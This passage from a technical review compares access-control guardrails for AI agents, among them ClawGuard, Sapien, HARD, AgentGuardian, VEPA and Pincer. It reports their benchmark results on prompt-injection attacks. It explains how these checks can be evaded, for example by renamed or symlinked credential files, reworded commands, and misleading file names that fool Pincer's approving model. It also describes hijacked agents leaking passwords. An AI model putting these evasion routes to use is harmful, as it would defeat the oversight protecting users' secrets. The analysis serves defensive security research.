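| Files | Paths the task may use and paths it must not use | Deny folders of login and cloud keys, `*.env` and `*secret*` |
| Network | Domains the task must contact and domains it must not contact | Deny private IP addresses and link shorteners; ask about any unlisted endpoint |
| Commands | Tools and shell commands to allow or deny, and types of command that need approval | Deny commands that wipe the disk; ask before installing packages |

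ClawGuard checks every command, file path and domain that it finds in a proposed action. It denies anything on a deny list, even if it's also on an allow list. It allows anything that is only on an allow list, and queues everything else for the user's approval. The strictest result applies to the whole action, so a permitted command can't open a forbidden file that it names. If the user rejects the request or doesn't answer in time, ClawGuard blocks the action.

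Three other components support the lists. One looks for shell commands that seem disguised and sends them to the queue. The sanitiser searches each tool's inputs and outputs for text shaped like a password or key and replaces it with a placeholder. The third uses a language model to review the contents of each skill before the agent first uses it.

The fixed base list and the generated rules can conflict, as the paper's worked example shows. The user asks for a summary of posts on pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. The generated rules allow the site, but the default base list denies it because attackers use such sites to collect stolen data. The base list takes priority, so ClawGuard should have blocked the first request, but in the example it goes through. A user who needed the site would have to ask the operator to change the base list.

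### The web shop under ClawGuard

Suppose a developer asks the web shop's agent to fix how the checkout page rounds prices. The model might allow the folder with the checkout code and its tests. The base list denies `config/secrets.env`, even through a symbolic link, because ClawGuard compares the resolved path. The relocated credentials in `config/app-settings.yaml` and the delivery key in `docs/shipping-notes.txt` are on neither list, so ClawGuard asks the developer before the agent can read them.

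This clearly improves on the original deny list, which allowed both reads without anyone's approval. But the developer sees only a request to read a settings file or notes about shipping, and could easily approve it.

The next day, the developer asks for new shop colours. The agent now needs `config/app-settings.yaml`, so the model adds it to the allow list, and the agent can read the database password in that file. The model can work out from the request which file the task needs, but not what else the file contains.

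The sanitiser could still protect the password because it checks the text itself against its own static list of the forms that secrets usually take. The list covers passwords introduced by the word "password" in configuration files, and database addresses that contain a password. The agent would then see a placeholder, although it might write the placeholder over the real password if it saved the whole file again. The delivery key is harder to recognise because the general pattern for such keys requires a label like "api_key" followed by a colon or equals sign, so it would miss a key pasted into an ordinary sentence.

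ClawGuard also shares two weaknesses with earlier path checks. It misses files that a permitted command opens but does not name, and its `*secret*` pattern would block `docs/secrets-policy.md` even if the developer asked the agent to edit it.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five language models on six sets of attacks. In three sets, the attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or documents. The models resisted at least 92.78 per cent of these attacks without ClawGuard, so there was little room for ClawGuard to improve the results.

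Of the other three sets, SkillInject hides the instructions in malicious skills, while MCPTox and MCPSecurityBench hide them in the descriptions and responses of compromised tools. Averaged over the models, ClawGuard raised the share of attacks stopped from 56.67 to 86.67 per cent on SkillInject, from 62.10 to 89.50 per cent on MCPTox and from 75.86 to 94.21 per cent on MCPSecurityBench.

A list of files and addresses could not detect some of the remaining attacks. In one, a skill told the agent to give high scores to websites about green energy without reviewing them, which it could do using only legitimate files and commands.

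The generated rules may explain only part of ClawGuard's results. The fixed list or the review of skills might have stopped many of the attacks without them, and Zhao and colleagues don't report results with individual components switched off. The quality of the model also matters. On suspicious skills collected from a public site, most of the remaining failures occurred with the weaker models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poorer reviews and less precise rules, since ClawGuard uses the same model to review skills and write rules.

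The ClawGuard paper measured the system's effect on legitimate work with web, operating-system and coding tasks. When ClawGuard refused every request in the approval queue, agents completed 87.4 per cent as many tasks as they did without it. With up to three approvals per task, this rose to 95.1 per cent. Without any approvals, agents kept 94.9 per cent of their original performance on coding tasks, which were the least affected, and 78.5 per cent on web tasks.

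Zhao and colleagues also refused every request for approval in the security tests, so 87.4 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with those results. They did not measure how many attacks succeed when a real user answers the requests. A user who approves most requests would complete more work but would probably also let more attacks through.

### Needs that appear during the task

A rule written at the start can block legitimate work if the agent discovers only later what the task requires. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of Conseca-style allow lists. The user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model that wrote the allow list didn't permit sending email, reasoning that the user hadn't requested it and that it could leak data. One item required a reply, so the agent failed the task.

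The same thing can happen with endpoints. In an example from *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), an agent requests invoices from a service and learns that the address has been retired. It proposes a new address, but a check that only compares text can't easily determine whether this leads to the same invoices or to a risky new source of data. The same problem would arise if the web shop's delivery company changed its address during a task. ClawGuard would ask the user about the new address, while Conseca's prototype would return the denial to the agent and stop after repeated failures.

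Sapien, a later system that Tsai and Bagdasarian also worked on, delays writing some of its rules. For the to-do list, the first policy lets the agent only fetch the list and leaves the rules for later steps blank. Once the agent has the list, the model writes rules for the tasks on it. In the test, these rules allowed the agent to send an email, but only to the person who had sent the list.

Tiffany and colleagues compared the two approaches by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy still allows any way to reach the attacker's goal. On 212 attacks on long tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6 per cent and the allow lists 32.4 per cent. Sapien's policies also restrict the order of actions and their arguments, so postponing rules explains only part of the difference. Sapien had little effect on legitimate work. In a smaller test with four models, agents completed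 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without restrictions.

Postponing rules lets outside text influence them, which Conseca avoided. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who tells an agent to follow a list has chosen to trust whoever can edit it. This seems reasonable for a private to-do list but less so for a public web page. In their security test, they assumed that the attacker could do anything once attacker-controlled text had influenced a postponed rule.

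The method also requires the model to anticipate a gap from the request, but a tool may break halfway through and leave the agent needing a workaround that nobody planned for. To avoid blocking legitimate exploration, Sapien often leaves reading unrestricted when the request doesn't specify what to read. A request to "fix the login problem" might therefore let the web shop's agent read any file in the project, including those with credentials.

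### Learning a rule from a failure

In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) build rules from an agent's failures instead of from the user's request. Their system, HARD, updates two defences: a set of written instructions that the model reads, and a guardrail on tool calls, called the gate.

HARD runs the agent on a set of attacks, and a second language model grades each run. If an attack succeeds, another model decides which defence to improve. It chooses the gate when the run contains a specific harmful call that a rule could recognise without blocking much ordinary work. When its confidence in that choice is below 0.55, HARD updates the instructions instead.

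For a gate rule, the next model must find the call that did the damage. This call is often in the middle of the run, because the agent may spend its last few calls checking the result or tidying up. The model then identifies the "dangerous operand", the part of the call that makes it harmful, such as the path of a credentials file or the address that receives stolen data. If there is no such part, the model should not write a rule. Otherwise, it writes a text pattern for the tool's arguments, and HARD adds this to the gate. The old gate rules stay in force automatically. HARD processes failures in batches of eight, then runs the attacks again with the updated defences.

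To limit over-blocking, the prompts tell the model not to base a rule on the details of one test or on a folder that harmless tasks also use. Before finishing a rule, the model must consider whether it would match a harmless task and, if so, narrow it.

However, these safeguards depend on the model following its instructions. New rules take effect immediately, without being tested on harmless tasks. HARD's general description treats a failed legitimate task as a reason to revise the defences, but the experiments collect only successful attacks. The loop therefore has no direct way to detect that a rule blocks too much, and the gate never removes rules. *ActGov* (2026) describes a more cautious design. A model proposes rules from failures and from records of harmless tasks, but the rules must pass formal checks and an administrator's review before deployment. This is slower, but a reviewer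 might also notice misleading failures planted by an attacker.

Ruan and colleagues found one serious case of over-blocking when they changed the model that writes the updates. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, the agent completed only 7.2 per cent of the legitimate work in tasks that included an attack, compared with 57.8 per cent without HARD. With the other three models, it completed between 74.1 and 85.9 per cent. The GPT-5.5 version scored 94.9 per cent on harmless tasks without an attack, so testing on those tasks alone would not have revealed the problem.

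### Results on unseen attacks

For each type of attack, Ruan and colleagues used about half of the tasks to develop the defences and the rest to test them. The table gives the percentage of test attacks that succeeded. "Best hand-written" is the lowest result in each column among three existing defences.

| Defence | Direct request | Hidden in outside content | Planted in memory | Malicious skill | Gradual attack |
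|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 20.5 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 30.9 |
| Best hand-written | 36.1 | 19.2 | 36.5 | 39.5 | 24.1 |
| HARD, gate only | 53.0 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 45.7 | 26.5 |
| HARD, instructions only | 16.9 | 1.3 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| HARD, both | 12.1 | 1.3 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

HARD clearly beats the hand-written defences when it updates both parts, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the paper's text and table disagree. For example, the text gives 6.7 per cent for attacks planted in memory, while the table gives 13.9 per cent. Both are far below the result for the hand-written defences.

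Most of the improvement comes from the instructions. The gate alone beats the best hand-written defence only on attacks planted in memory, and it does worse on three of the other four types. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to learn a reliable list, because the instructions work only when the model follows them, so they can't provide the independent check that Anderson's reference monitor requires.

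On harmless tasks, the version with both parts scored between 91.0 and 97.0 per cent, about the same as the agent without HARD. That test used only 25 tasks, so it could easily have missed a rule that blocks something less common. The instructions seem to reduce the amount of legitimate work the agent completes when an attacker hides text in outside content. In that test, the share completed fell from 24.2 to 6.7 per cent with the instructions alone. Ruan and colleagues attribute the low scores on this test mainly to its difficulty, but that doesn't explain the drop.

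### Renaming a file after the rule is learned

Suppose the web shop's team uses HARD, and in a test run a hidden instruction makes the agent read `config/app-settings.yaml` and send the password to an outside address. The grader records a failure. The model then identifies the path as the dangerous operand and adds a rule that blocks reading it. HARD now covers the relocated credentials without anyone editing the list, which is an advantage over a static list.

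The rule also stops the agent from changing the shop's colours. The model could avoid this by blocking the outgoing request instead, but the agent could still read the password and perhaps send it elsewhere.

If the team later renames the file to `config/shop.yaml`, the rule no longer matches. A symbolic link would also get past it, because the gate compares patterns with the text of the tool call, and Ruan and colleagues don't describe a step that resolves paths first. HARD could learn the new name after another failure, and learning can add names to the list faster than a person would. But a learned text pattern still depends on the file's name, so each further name might require another failure.

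The paper reports the same weakness with commands. In one test, HARD learned from a single failure a pattern that blocked a search for programs with special privileges. But in another, a learned rule matched only when two suspicious terms were on the same line, so it missed a malicious program that had them on different lines. In a gradual attack, the attacker reworded a command over several steps, and none of the 18 rules in the gate matched it.

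The totals for gradual attacks are consistent with these examples. Over five rounds, the gate grew from no rules to 97. Attack success fell from 36.6 to 23.2 per cent on the tasks used for learning, but only from 28.9 to 26.5 per cent on unseen tasks. If the unseen tasks were the same 83 used for the direct attacks, the 97 rules stopped only two more attacks.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that literal rules generalise poorly. They suggest the gate can even weaken the instructions, because failures sent to the gate are no longer used to improve them. This might explain why the instructions alone let through 4.8 per cent of gradual attacks, while the two together let through 12.1 per cent.

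A system could respond to a failure by labelling the file involved, so that the file stays protected if it is renamed, but Ruan and colleagues did not test this. Such a system would still depend on the grader noticing the failure. In their tests, the grader judges harm by written criteria for each task. If the web shop's criteria don't mention the delivery key, the grader may treat a run that leaks it as a success, and HARD would have no failure to learn from.

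## Access rules learned from recorded runs

HARD adds a rule only after an attack has succeeded and a grader has detected it. Other systems record what a program or agent does during normal operation, then allow roughly the same actions later and block the rest. This produces an allow list that nobody has to write from scratch.

### AppArmor's learning mode

In AppArmor, an administrator starts with a rough profile for a program and switches it to complain mode, also known as learning mode. According to AppArmor's manual, the program can then use resources its profile has no rule for, and AppArmor logs each such access. Explicit deny rules still apply. Because the log covers only the files the program opens, SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* tells administrators to try out all the program's functions, which can take days or weeks.

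A second tool, `aa-logprof`, goes through the log and prompts the administrator about each access. It shows the path, the type of access and a severity rating, and suggests rules. In one of SUSE's examples, a file server has opened the picture `/y2k.jpg`. The administrator can allow that file, all JPEG files in the folder, or the whole directory tree. A wide pattern avoids many later prompts but also permits access to files that the program has never opened. SUSE advises more caution with patterns for writing than for reading. After a few rounds, the administrator reviews the profile and switches it to enforce mode, in which AppArmor blocks whatever the profile doesn't allow.

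According to AppArmor's manual page *AA-LOGPROF(8)*, aa-logprof preselects "allow" for accesses logged in complain mode and "deny" for the others. If the tool suggests any patterns, it preselects the shortest, which is usually the broadest. An administrator who accepts every default may therefore permit everything the program accessed and much more.

Complain mode provides no security while it is on. The manual warns against using it in a hostile environment, where AppArmor may record bad behaviour as something the program needs. A similar problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose the web shop's team runs its agent in complain mode for two weeks, and the agent opens `config/app-settings.yaml` several times to change the shop's colours. The log then records that path as one the agent needs, so the finished profile lets the agent read the file, including the database password.

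### How AgentGuardian turns runs into rules

A web server opens mostly the same files every day, so a few weeks of logs may cover most of what it needs. Agents are less predictable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once. It adds that an agent has no developer to write its access policy, only a user who may know nothing about security. A list of exact paths from past runs would block many new tasks, so a system that learns rules for agents has to generalise from those paths.

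*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns a separate policy for each tool an agent uses. After deployment, the agent goes through a staging phase in which users give it normal tasks while a monitor records the prompts, the model's reasoning steps and its outputs. The outputs contain the tool calls, and later prompts contain the results. The researchers assume that nobody misuses the agent during this phase. As a precaution, the operator can discard very rare inputs or review them by hand.

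AgentGuardian first builds a graph of the order in which the agent may call its tools. The graph has an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. The agent in the paper's example lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them, and then searches the web. If it tried to search before reading anything, it would break the policy.

The system then learns which inputs each tool may receive:

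1. It converts each recorded call into 150 numbers. Of these, 64 represent the tool's input, 80 represent the type of tool, the model's reasoning and the result, and six record times and amounts of text.
2. It groups similar calls into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it derives text patterns from the beginnings and endings that the inputs share, and limits for the numerical values.
4. A language model merges the patterns into a smaller set.

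A call to tool *T* must satisfy *G* ∧ (*R*₁ ∨ *R*₂ ∨ … ∨ *R*ₖ). *G* is true if the preceding calls follow a permitted route through the graph, and each *R*ᵢ is true if the call's input fits the text patterns and numerical limits of cluster *i*.

In the paper's example, the learned rule for the agent's file-reading tool applies between 07:33 and 20:25. Abaev and colleagues describe its path pattern as limiting the agent to text files in the `Cars` and `AI` folders, but the pattern has a third alternative that matches any string without spaces. The rule would therefore accept almost any relative path that ends in `.txt`, including the web shop's `docs/shipping-notes.txt`, which contains the delivery key. This mistake is easy to miss, even though the researchers present readable policies as one of the system's strengths.

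The error may have arisen when the language model merged the patterns. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), a study of language models that derive access rules from data, concludes that the models are too erratic for unsupervised use in large organisations and suggests that a separate program should verify each proposed set of rules. Abaev and colleagues don't describe such a check.

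Learned allow lists handle relocated sensitive data better than deny lists do. If the web shop's team moved its credentials to a file that the agent had never opened in staging, and no pattern on the allow list covered the new name, AgentGuardian would block the read.

### Results on two applications

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic on the web and in a local folder, then emails a summary. IT Support diagnoses faults on a simulated computer. For each application, the researchers generated 100 legitimate tasks, used 60 to learn the policies, and kept 40 for testing. They also wrote ten test tasks with malicious or misleading inputs.

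| Application | Malicious or misleading tasks allowed | Legitimate tasks blocked | Legitimate tasks that failed through the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT Support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Total | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

The false-allow rate is 10 per cent, but 20 attempts are too few to measure it well. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate for attempts like these could be between about 1 and 32 per cent.

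Some of the attempts also look easy to detect. Both published examples for the Knowledge Assistant contain a malformed email address, which a simple format check would reject. An attacker's well-formed address would be a harder test, particularly since the legitimate tasks included a Gmail address. A pattern that allows ordinary Gmail users would also allow an attacker who uses Gmail.

Four of the eight false blocks occurred because the input was unusually long or the task took unusually long, even though the test allowed up to twice the learned limit. In the other four, the agent called its tools in an order that hadn't appeared in staging. Abaev and colleagues conclude that they need to record a wider range of legitimate work. None of the false blocks came from the text patterns, which could mean that the patterns are accurate or that they are too loose.

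In the six tasks in the last column, GPT-4.1 invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian flagged all six as violations, so it can also catch some of a model's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the number of such tasks rose to 37. If a weak model runs during staging, its planning errors enter the record and make the learned policies worse.

The learned rules also depend on how many tasks are recorded. The pattern learned for the file-writing tool accepted any text after ten tasks but was much more restrictive after 60. The researchers did not measure how many attacks each version would have stopped, so it is unclear whether 60 tasks are enough.

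### What an access record reveals about sensitivity

AgentGuardian learns which actions are normal and doesn't try to work out which files are sensitive. A more ambitious system could look for signs of sensitivity in the recorded runs, such as how rarely anyone reads a file, how few people or programs use it, and what they do after reading it.

How rarely a file is opened is a poor guide to whether it is sensitive. Suppose the web shop's project has 1,000 files, five of which contain secrets, and nobody opened 300 of the files more than once last month. Most of those 300 are old product photos, licence texts and scripts that the team needed only once. If two of the secrets are among them, a rule that treats rare files as sensitive protects two secrets, misses three, and restricts 298 harmless files. The chance that a file contains a secret is 0.67 per cent among the rare files, barely above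 the 0.5 per cent across the whole project.

The secrets that such a rule misses may be the most important. The shop's software reads the database password from `config/app-settings.yaml` every time it starts, so that file could be one of the most frequently read in the project. A rule based on frequency alone would classify it as ordinary, like the shop's home page.

The number of programs that read a file is a similarly unreliable sign of its sensitivity. Only one program may read a private key, but the same is true of most caches and temporary files. A password that five services share has more readers, and its theft would do more damage. A change in who reads a file is more informative. If only the deployment script has ever opened a file and the agent now asks for it, the guardrail has a good reason to check with someone. But the same change will occur for a legitimate reason the first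 time a developer asks the agent to repair the deployment script.

A network request soon after a read is a better warning sign, because a thief has to get the secret out. To detect this sequence, the guardrail must keep a record of earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that access restrictions alone can't enforce a rule whose violation depends on what has already happened. One of its examples is a rule that a high-risk agent needs a person's approval before any external action. The guardrail can enforce this rule only by checking the run so far for that approval.

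AgentGuardian records the order of tool calls but not which file the agent read. In the paper's example, searching the web after reading a file is normal, so the graph permits it whatever the file contained, even though the search query can leak the file's text. The Knowledge Assistant's job is to read local files and email a summary. Stealing the files by email would produce the same list of tool calls, so only the rules on the inputs could distinguish the two.

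Sending data out is also common in harmless work. Taneja and Weber tested two more detectors on the documentation of 29,257 skills that every scanner had rated clean. A detector for data sent to a fixed outside domain flagged 4.4 per cent of the skills, and one for credentials written directly into a command flagged 1.5 per cent. They left both detectors out of their product because ordinary connections to online services often work this way. The percentages are approximate because Taneja and Weber later found a fault in the code that extracted the commands.

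### Why most alarms are false

As with Tether, even a much better signal would produce mostly false alarms if hostile accesses were rare. Suppose a guardrail checks 10,000 accesses, of which five are hostile. It detects 95 per cent of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it raises 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,995 = 99.95 false ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of its alarms are correct.

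In general, if *π* is the share of accesses that are hostile, *r* the share of hostile accesses detected, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In this example, catching more of the hostile accesses would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the guardrail caught all five, only 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one false alarm in every 2,100 harmless accesses.

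The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* credits the researcher Axelsson with showing how this limits the detection of attacks. It cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts came from real attacks.

Tests of agent guardrails often include far more attacks than a real system would encounter. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of systems that look for signs of attack in an agent's recorded tool calls. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

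Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves. One combined counts of the tools an agent called with features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. It caught 77 per cent of the attacked runs and flagged 19 per cent of the harmless ones. If 2 per cent of runs were attacks, 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be right. That share would be 11.7 per cent if all the harmless runs were routine, and 3.9 per cent if they were all hard cases that are easily mistaken for attacks. A run in which an agent opens an unusual file for a good reason is likely to be a hard case.

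*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector of failed runs. At least about 97 per cent of its flags were correct on a test set in which 87 per cent of the runs had failed. If 1 per cent of runs failed, 6 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to AgentGuardian. A fifth of its test tasks were malicious or misleading, and 18 of its 26 blocks were correct, excluding the six model errors. If only one task in 50 were malicious and AgentGuardian's error rates stayed the same, about 15 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

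### Frozen rules and continued learning

AppArmor and AgentGuardian normally learn rules first and enforce them afterwards. Once the rules are frozen, an attacker can't use new runs to change them, but they may no longer suit the agent's work. To simulate tools added after training, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors. With every name hidden, the detector described above flagged 66 per cent of harmless runs, up from 19 per cent. New tasks that used familiar tools made little difference. Retraining is therefore most important when an agent with frozen rules is given new tools. Abaev and colleagues say that operators can update AgentGuardian's policies periodically, but they did not test this.

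*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that keeps learning while it enforces its rules. After each batch of actions, it receives feedback on whether it should have allowed or refused them. A language model proposes changes to the rules, and ordinary code rejects any set of rules that is malformed or contains two rules that could give opposite answers for the same action.

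A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough evidence supports it. VEPA counts the past actions for which the feedback agrees with the rule (*s*) and those for which it disagrees (*c*). It represents its uncertainty about the rule's error rate as the distribution Beta(*α*₀ + *c*, *β*₀ + *s*), where *α*₀ and *β*₀ express the initial assumption. The rule becomes active when a high quantile of this distribution, which serves as a pessimistic estimate of the error rate, is at or below the operator's limit.

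Suppose the operator sets the limit at 10 per cent, uses the 95 per cent quantile, and starts with *α*₀ = *β*₀ = 1, which treats all error rates as equally likely. A rule that the feedback has never contradicted becomes active after 28 supporting cases. If the next case contradicts it, VEPA deactivates the rule until it has 44 supporting cases in total, whereas HARD's gate never removes a rule.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a mixed stream of events from three safety benchmarks. They used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a guardrail allows harmful actions or blocks legitimate ones. After ten rounds, VEPA scored about 0.86. LiSA and AGrail, two adaptive guardrails that store their lessons as text for a language model, scored 0.80 and 0.78. When the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the feedback at random, VEPA scored 0.81, LiSA 0.76 and AGrail 0.77. This shows some resistance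 to honest mistakes, but random errors don't test resistance to an attacker, who would choose which feedback to corrupt.

The evidence requirement accounts for only a small part of VEPA's advantage. Removing it lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the code that checks the rules lowered it by 0.13.

VEPA also needs information that an access log doesn't contain. It needs feedback from a person or another system, and it uses a language model to fill in details of each action, such as whether the data is confidential. A learned rule against sending confidential data to outsiders would protect the web shop's delivery key only if that model had labelled the key as confidential. Other systems, such as the authoriser Pincer, use one user's access history as evidence.

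### When a clean record is long enough

A guardrail that continues to learn can also ask for approval less often. Taneja and Weber's trust ledger counts approvals and resets the count to zero after a rejection. It keeps separate records for different repositories, so an agent can earn the right to edit documentation in one without gaining any rights in another.

Taneja and Weber propose these thresholds for different kinds of action:

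| Kind of action | Tolerated share of harmful actions | Clean approvals needed in a row | Expected number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, documentation, tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies | 2% | 149 | 965 |

The product still uses a single threshold for every class that can graduate. The default is ten approvals, the number that Taneja and Weber criticise.

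The last column is much higher than the one before it because each rejection restarts the count. Each value in it equals (1 − *qᴺ*) / ((1 − *q*)*qᴺ*), where *q* is the chance that an action is clean and *N* is the number of clean actions needed in a row. The table assumes that the agent causes harm exactly as often as the operator will tolerate. More reliable agents need far fewer reviews. If 1 per cent of an agent's shell commands were harmful, it would need about 81 reviews to reach 59 clean approvals in a row.

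But an agent whose shell commands were harmful 10 per cent of the time, twice the tolerated share, would also graduate eventually, after about 5,000 reviews on average. The 95 per cent confidence from 59 consecutive approvals applies only to a single series, and under the ledger's rules the agent can start a new series after every rejection. An operator could guard against this by also limiting the share of rejections over the whole record.

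Taneja and Weber themselves raise a different objection. The ledger measures how often an agent fails while a person reviews its actions, but the operator needs to know how often it will fail without review. Small risks also add up. If 0.5 per cent of an agent's actions were harmful, 1,000 unattended actions would include five harmful ones on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3 per cent.

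Access to credentials is among the 13 classes that never graduate, so the ledger would always require review for a command that the classifier recognised as reading a secret. But in the web shop, a command that opens `config/app-settings.yaml` to check the colours would probably count as an ordinary read, because the command doesn't mention a credential. Under the proposed thresholds, the agent could read the database password without review after 29 uneventful approvals.

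## Pincer, an authoriser that learns from a user's access history

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a system that uses one person's history to decide which files a coding agent may open for each task. Taneja and Weber's ledger counts clean approvals but doesn't record which files each task needed. A guardrail could use that record to spot unusual requests. If every earlier repair of the web shop's checkout page involved only the checkout code and its tests, a request for the database settings during the next repair is suspicious.

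Pincer is meant to fix two problems with permission prompts. Users who grant a permission in a hurry rarely revoke it, so permissions accumulate. Users also pay less attention to each prompt as more appear. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of the prompts from its coding agent. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but the high rate suggests the prompts stop very little.

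A better permanent setting would not solve this, because an agent needs different access for different tasks. In an example from the same paper, a common type of GitHub access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A read-only token for a single repository would be safer, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

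### Files instead of commands

Pincer uses two language models. One, the worker, carries out the user's task. The other, which Rathee and colleagues call the digital twin, answers the worker's requests for permission in place of the user. At the start of a task, the worker can see the names and paths of files but can't open them. To open a file, it calls a tool with the path and the type of access, such as reading or writing. If the twin approves the request, the worker keeps that access until the task ends.

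The twin decides whether the worker may read or write a particular file for this task, whichever program opens it, so it doesn't have to predict what a command will do. Claude Code's auto mode reviews commands instead, and Rathee and colleagues cite a stress test in which it let through most of the unsafe operations. The twin also makes fewer decisions, since an agent may run dozens of commands on the same few files.

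Because Pincer decides by file, it can't detect that a worker has copied one file into another if the worker may read the first and write to the second. Tether could detect this. Rathee and colleagues therefore recommend using Pincer together with a check on commands, such as auto mode.

The operating system enforces the twin's decisions. The worker runs in a container under its own unprivileged user account, while the files stay on the host machine. Linux can attach an access control list to each file or directory to define finer-grained access rights, as the manual page *acl(5)* describes. When the twin grants a request, Pincer adds an entry for the worker's account to the file's list and later removes it. Without that entry, the kernel refuses the read, whether it comes from a shell command, a test suite or a helper program. Pincer would therefore stop the helper that got past static path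 resolution in Qin and colleagues' test. The separate account also lets the kernel distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs.

The access control list is attached to the file, not its name, so a symbolic link to a closed file doesn't give access to it. However, if the twin approved a link such as `db-login.txt`, the new entry would normally go on the link's target. Pincer therefore needs to resolve links before it consults the twin, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

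### Prompts and the files they needed

The twin keeps a record of the user's current and past prompts and of any permissions the user has granted. Rathee and colleagues treat this record as trusted because it comes from the user, but it often doesn't show which files a task needs. In their example, the user asks the agent to summarise some tax documents without saying where they are.

Pincer therefore takes the missing information from the agent's logs and stores it with the prompt. The entry for the tax task shows that the agent read `/taxes/w2.txt` and `/taxes/return2025.txt`. The next time the user asks about taxes, the twin can look up which folder earlier tax tasks used.

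AgentGuardian turned its recorded runs into fixed text patterns. Pincer's twin instead judges each request by reading the record itself, so it can apply the record to tasks the user has never set before. But nobody can work out its answer in advance, and it might answer the same request differently another time.

Pincer logs every file the agent opened, whether the user, auto mode or the twin itself approved it, so the record also contains accesses that nobody reviewed. An attacker may have influenced some of those accesses, and may also influence the path in a new request, because the path comes from the worker. Rathee and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the worker, its tools, and the names and contents of files. They trust the user, the twin's model, Pincer's own code, the kernel and the container software.

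### Files with misleading names

These assumptions allow an attack that depends only on a file's name. Suppose the user shares a code repository with the attacker, who adds a file whose name suggests a corrected tax return, and a routine update copies it to the user's machine. When the user next asks for a summary of the tax documents, the worker finds the file, treats it as a misplaced document and requests permission to read it. The twin grants the request because the task is about taxes, the access history includes tax returns, and the file appears to be one. A worker under the attacker's control can also carry out the attack by giving a file a suitable name itself.

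The attack works because the name fits the user's history. A guardrail that learns from names is especially exposed, since each tax return in the record makes the next one look more plausible. A misleading name could also influence Conseca, because Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype treated file and folder names as trusted.

Research on program code supports the idea that language models rely too much on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed the names of functions and variables without changing what the programs did. In one test, a model had to choose which of two descriptions fitted a program. The wrong description belonged to the program that the misleading names came from. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

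| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Three of the four models did about as well with placeholders such as `var0` as with the original names, but misleading names lowered every score by at least 20 points. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading names similarly harmed smaller code models more than random strings did.

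The models that Shen and colleagues tested are old, and placeholders did reduce accuracy in their other tests. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging whether a single description fitted a program fell from 88.26 per cent to 79.73 per cent with placeholders. Names mattered much less when the code itself determined the answer. In a test on identifying a variable's type, changing the variable's name changed accuracy by no more than 3.2 points. A twin that can't read a file's contents has nothing to check the name against, so it is closer to the cases in which names reduced accuracy.

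### Replacing names with codes

Pincer hides the names from the twin with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn text into a code. The same text always produces the same code, but the codes look random to anyone without the key.

Take the path `/taxes/w2.txt`. Pincer splits it into the segments `taxes` and `w2.txt` and applies the function *F* with the key *k* to each. Suppose that *F*ₖ(`taxes`) is `4be1` and *F*ₖ(`w2.txt`) is `90c7`, although real codes would be longer. The path becomes `4be1/90c7`, and the twin receives this version wherever the path occurs in the access record or in a request. The user's prompts stay in plain words. Other paths in the example might look like this:

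| Path | What the twin receives |
|---|---|
| `/taxes/return2025.txt`, read for an earlier task | `4be1/d25a` |
| `/taxes/return2026.txt`, not read before | `4be1/07fe` |
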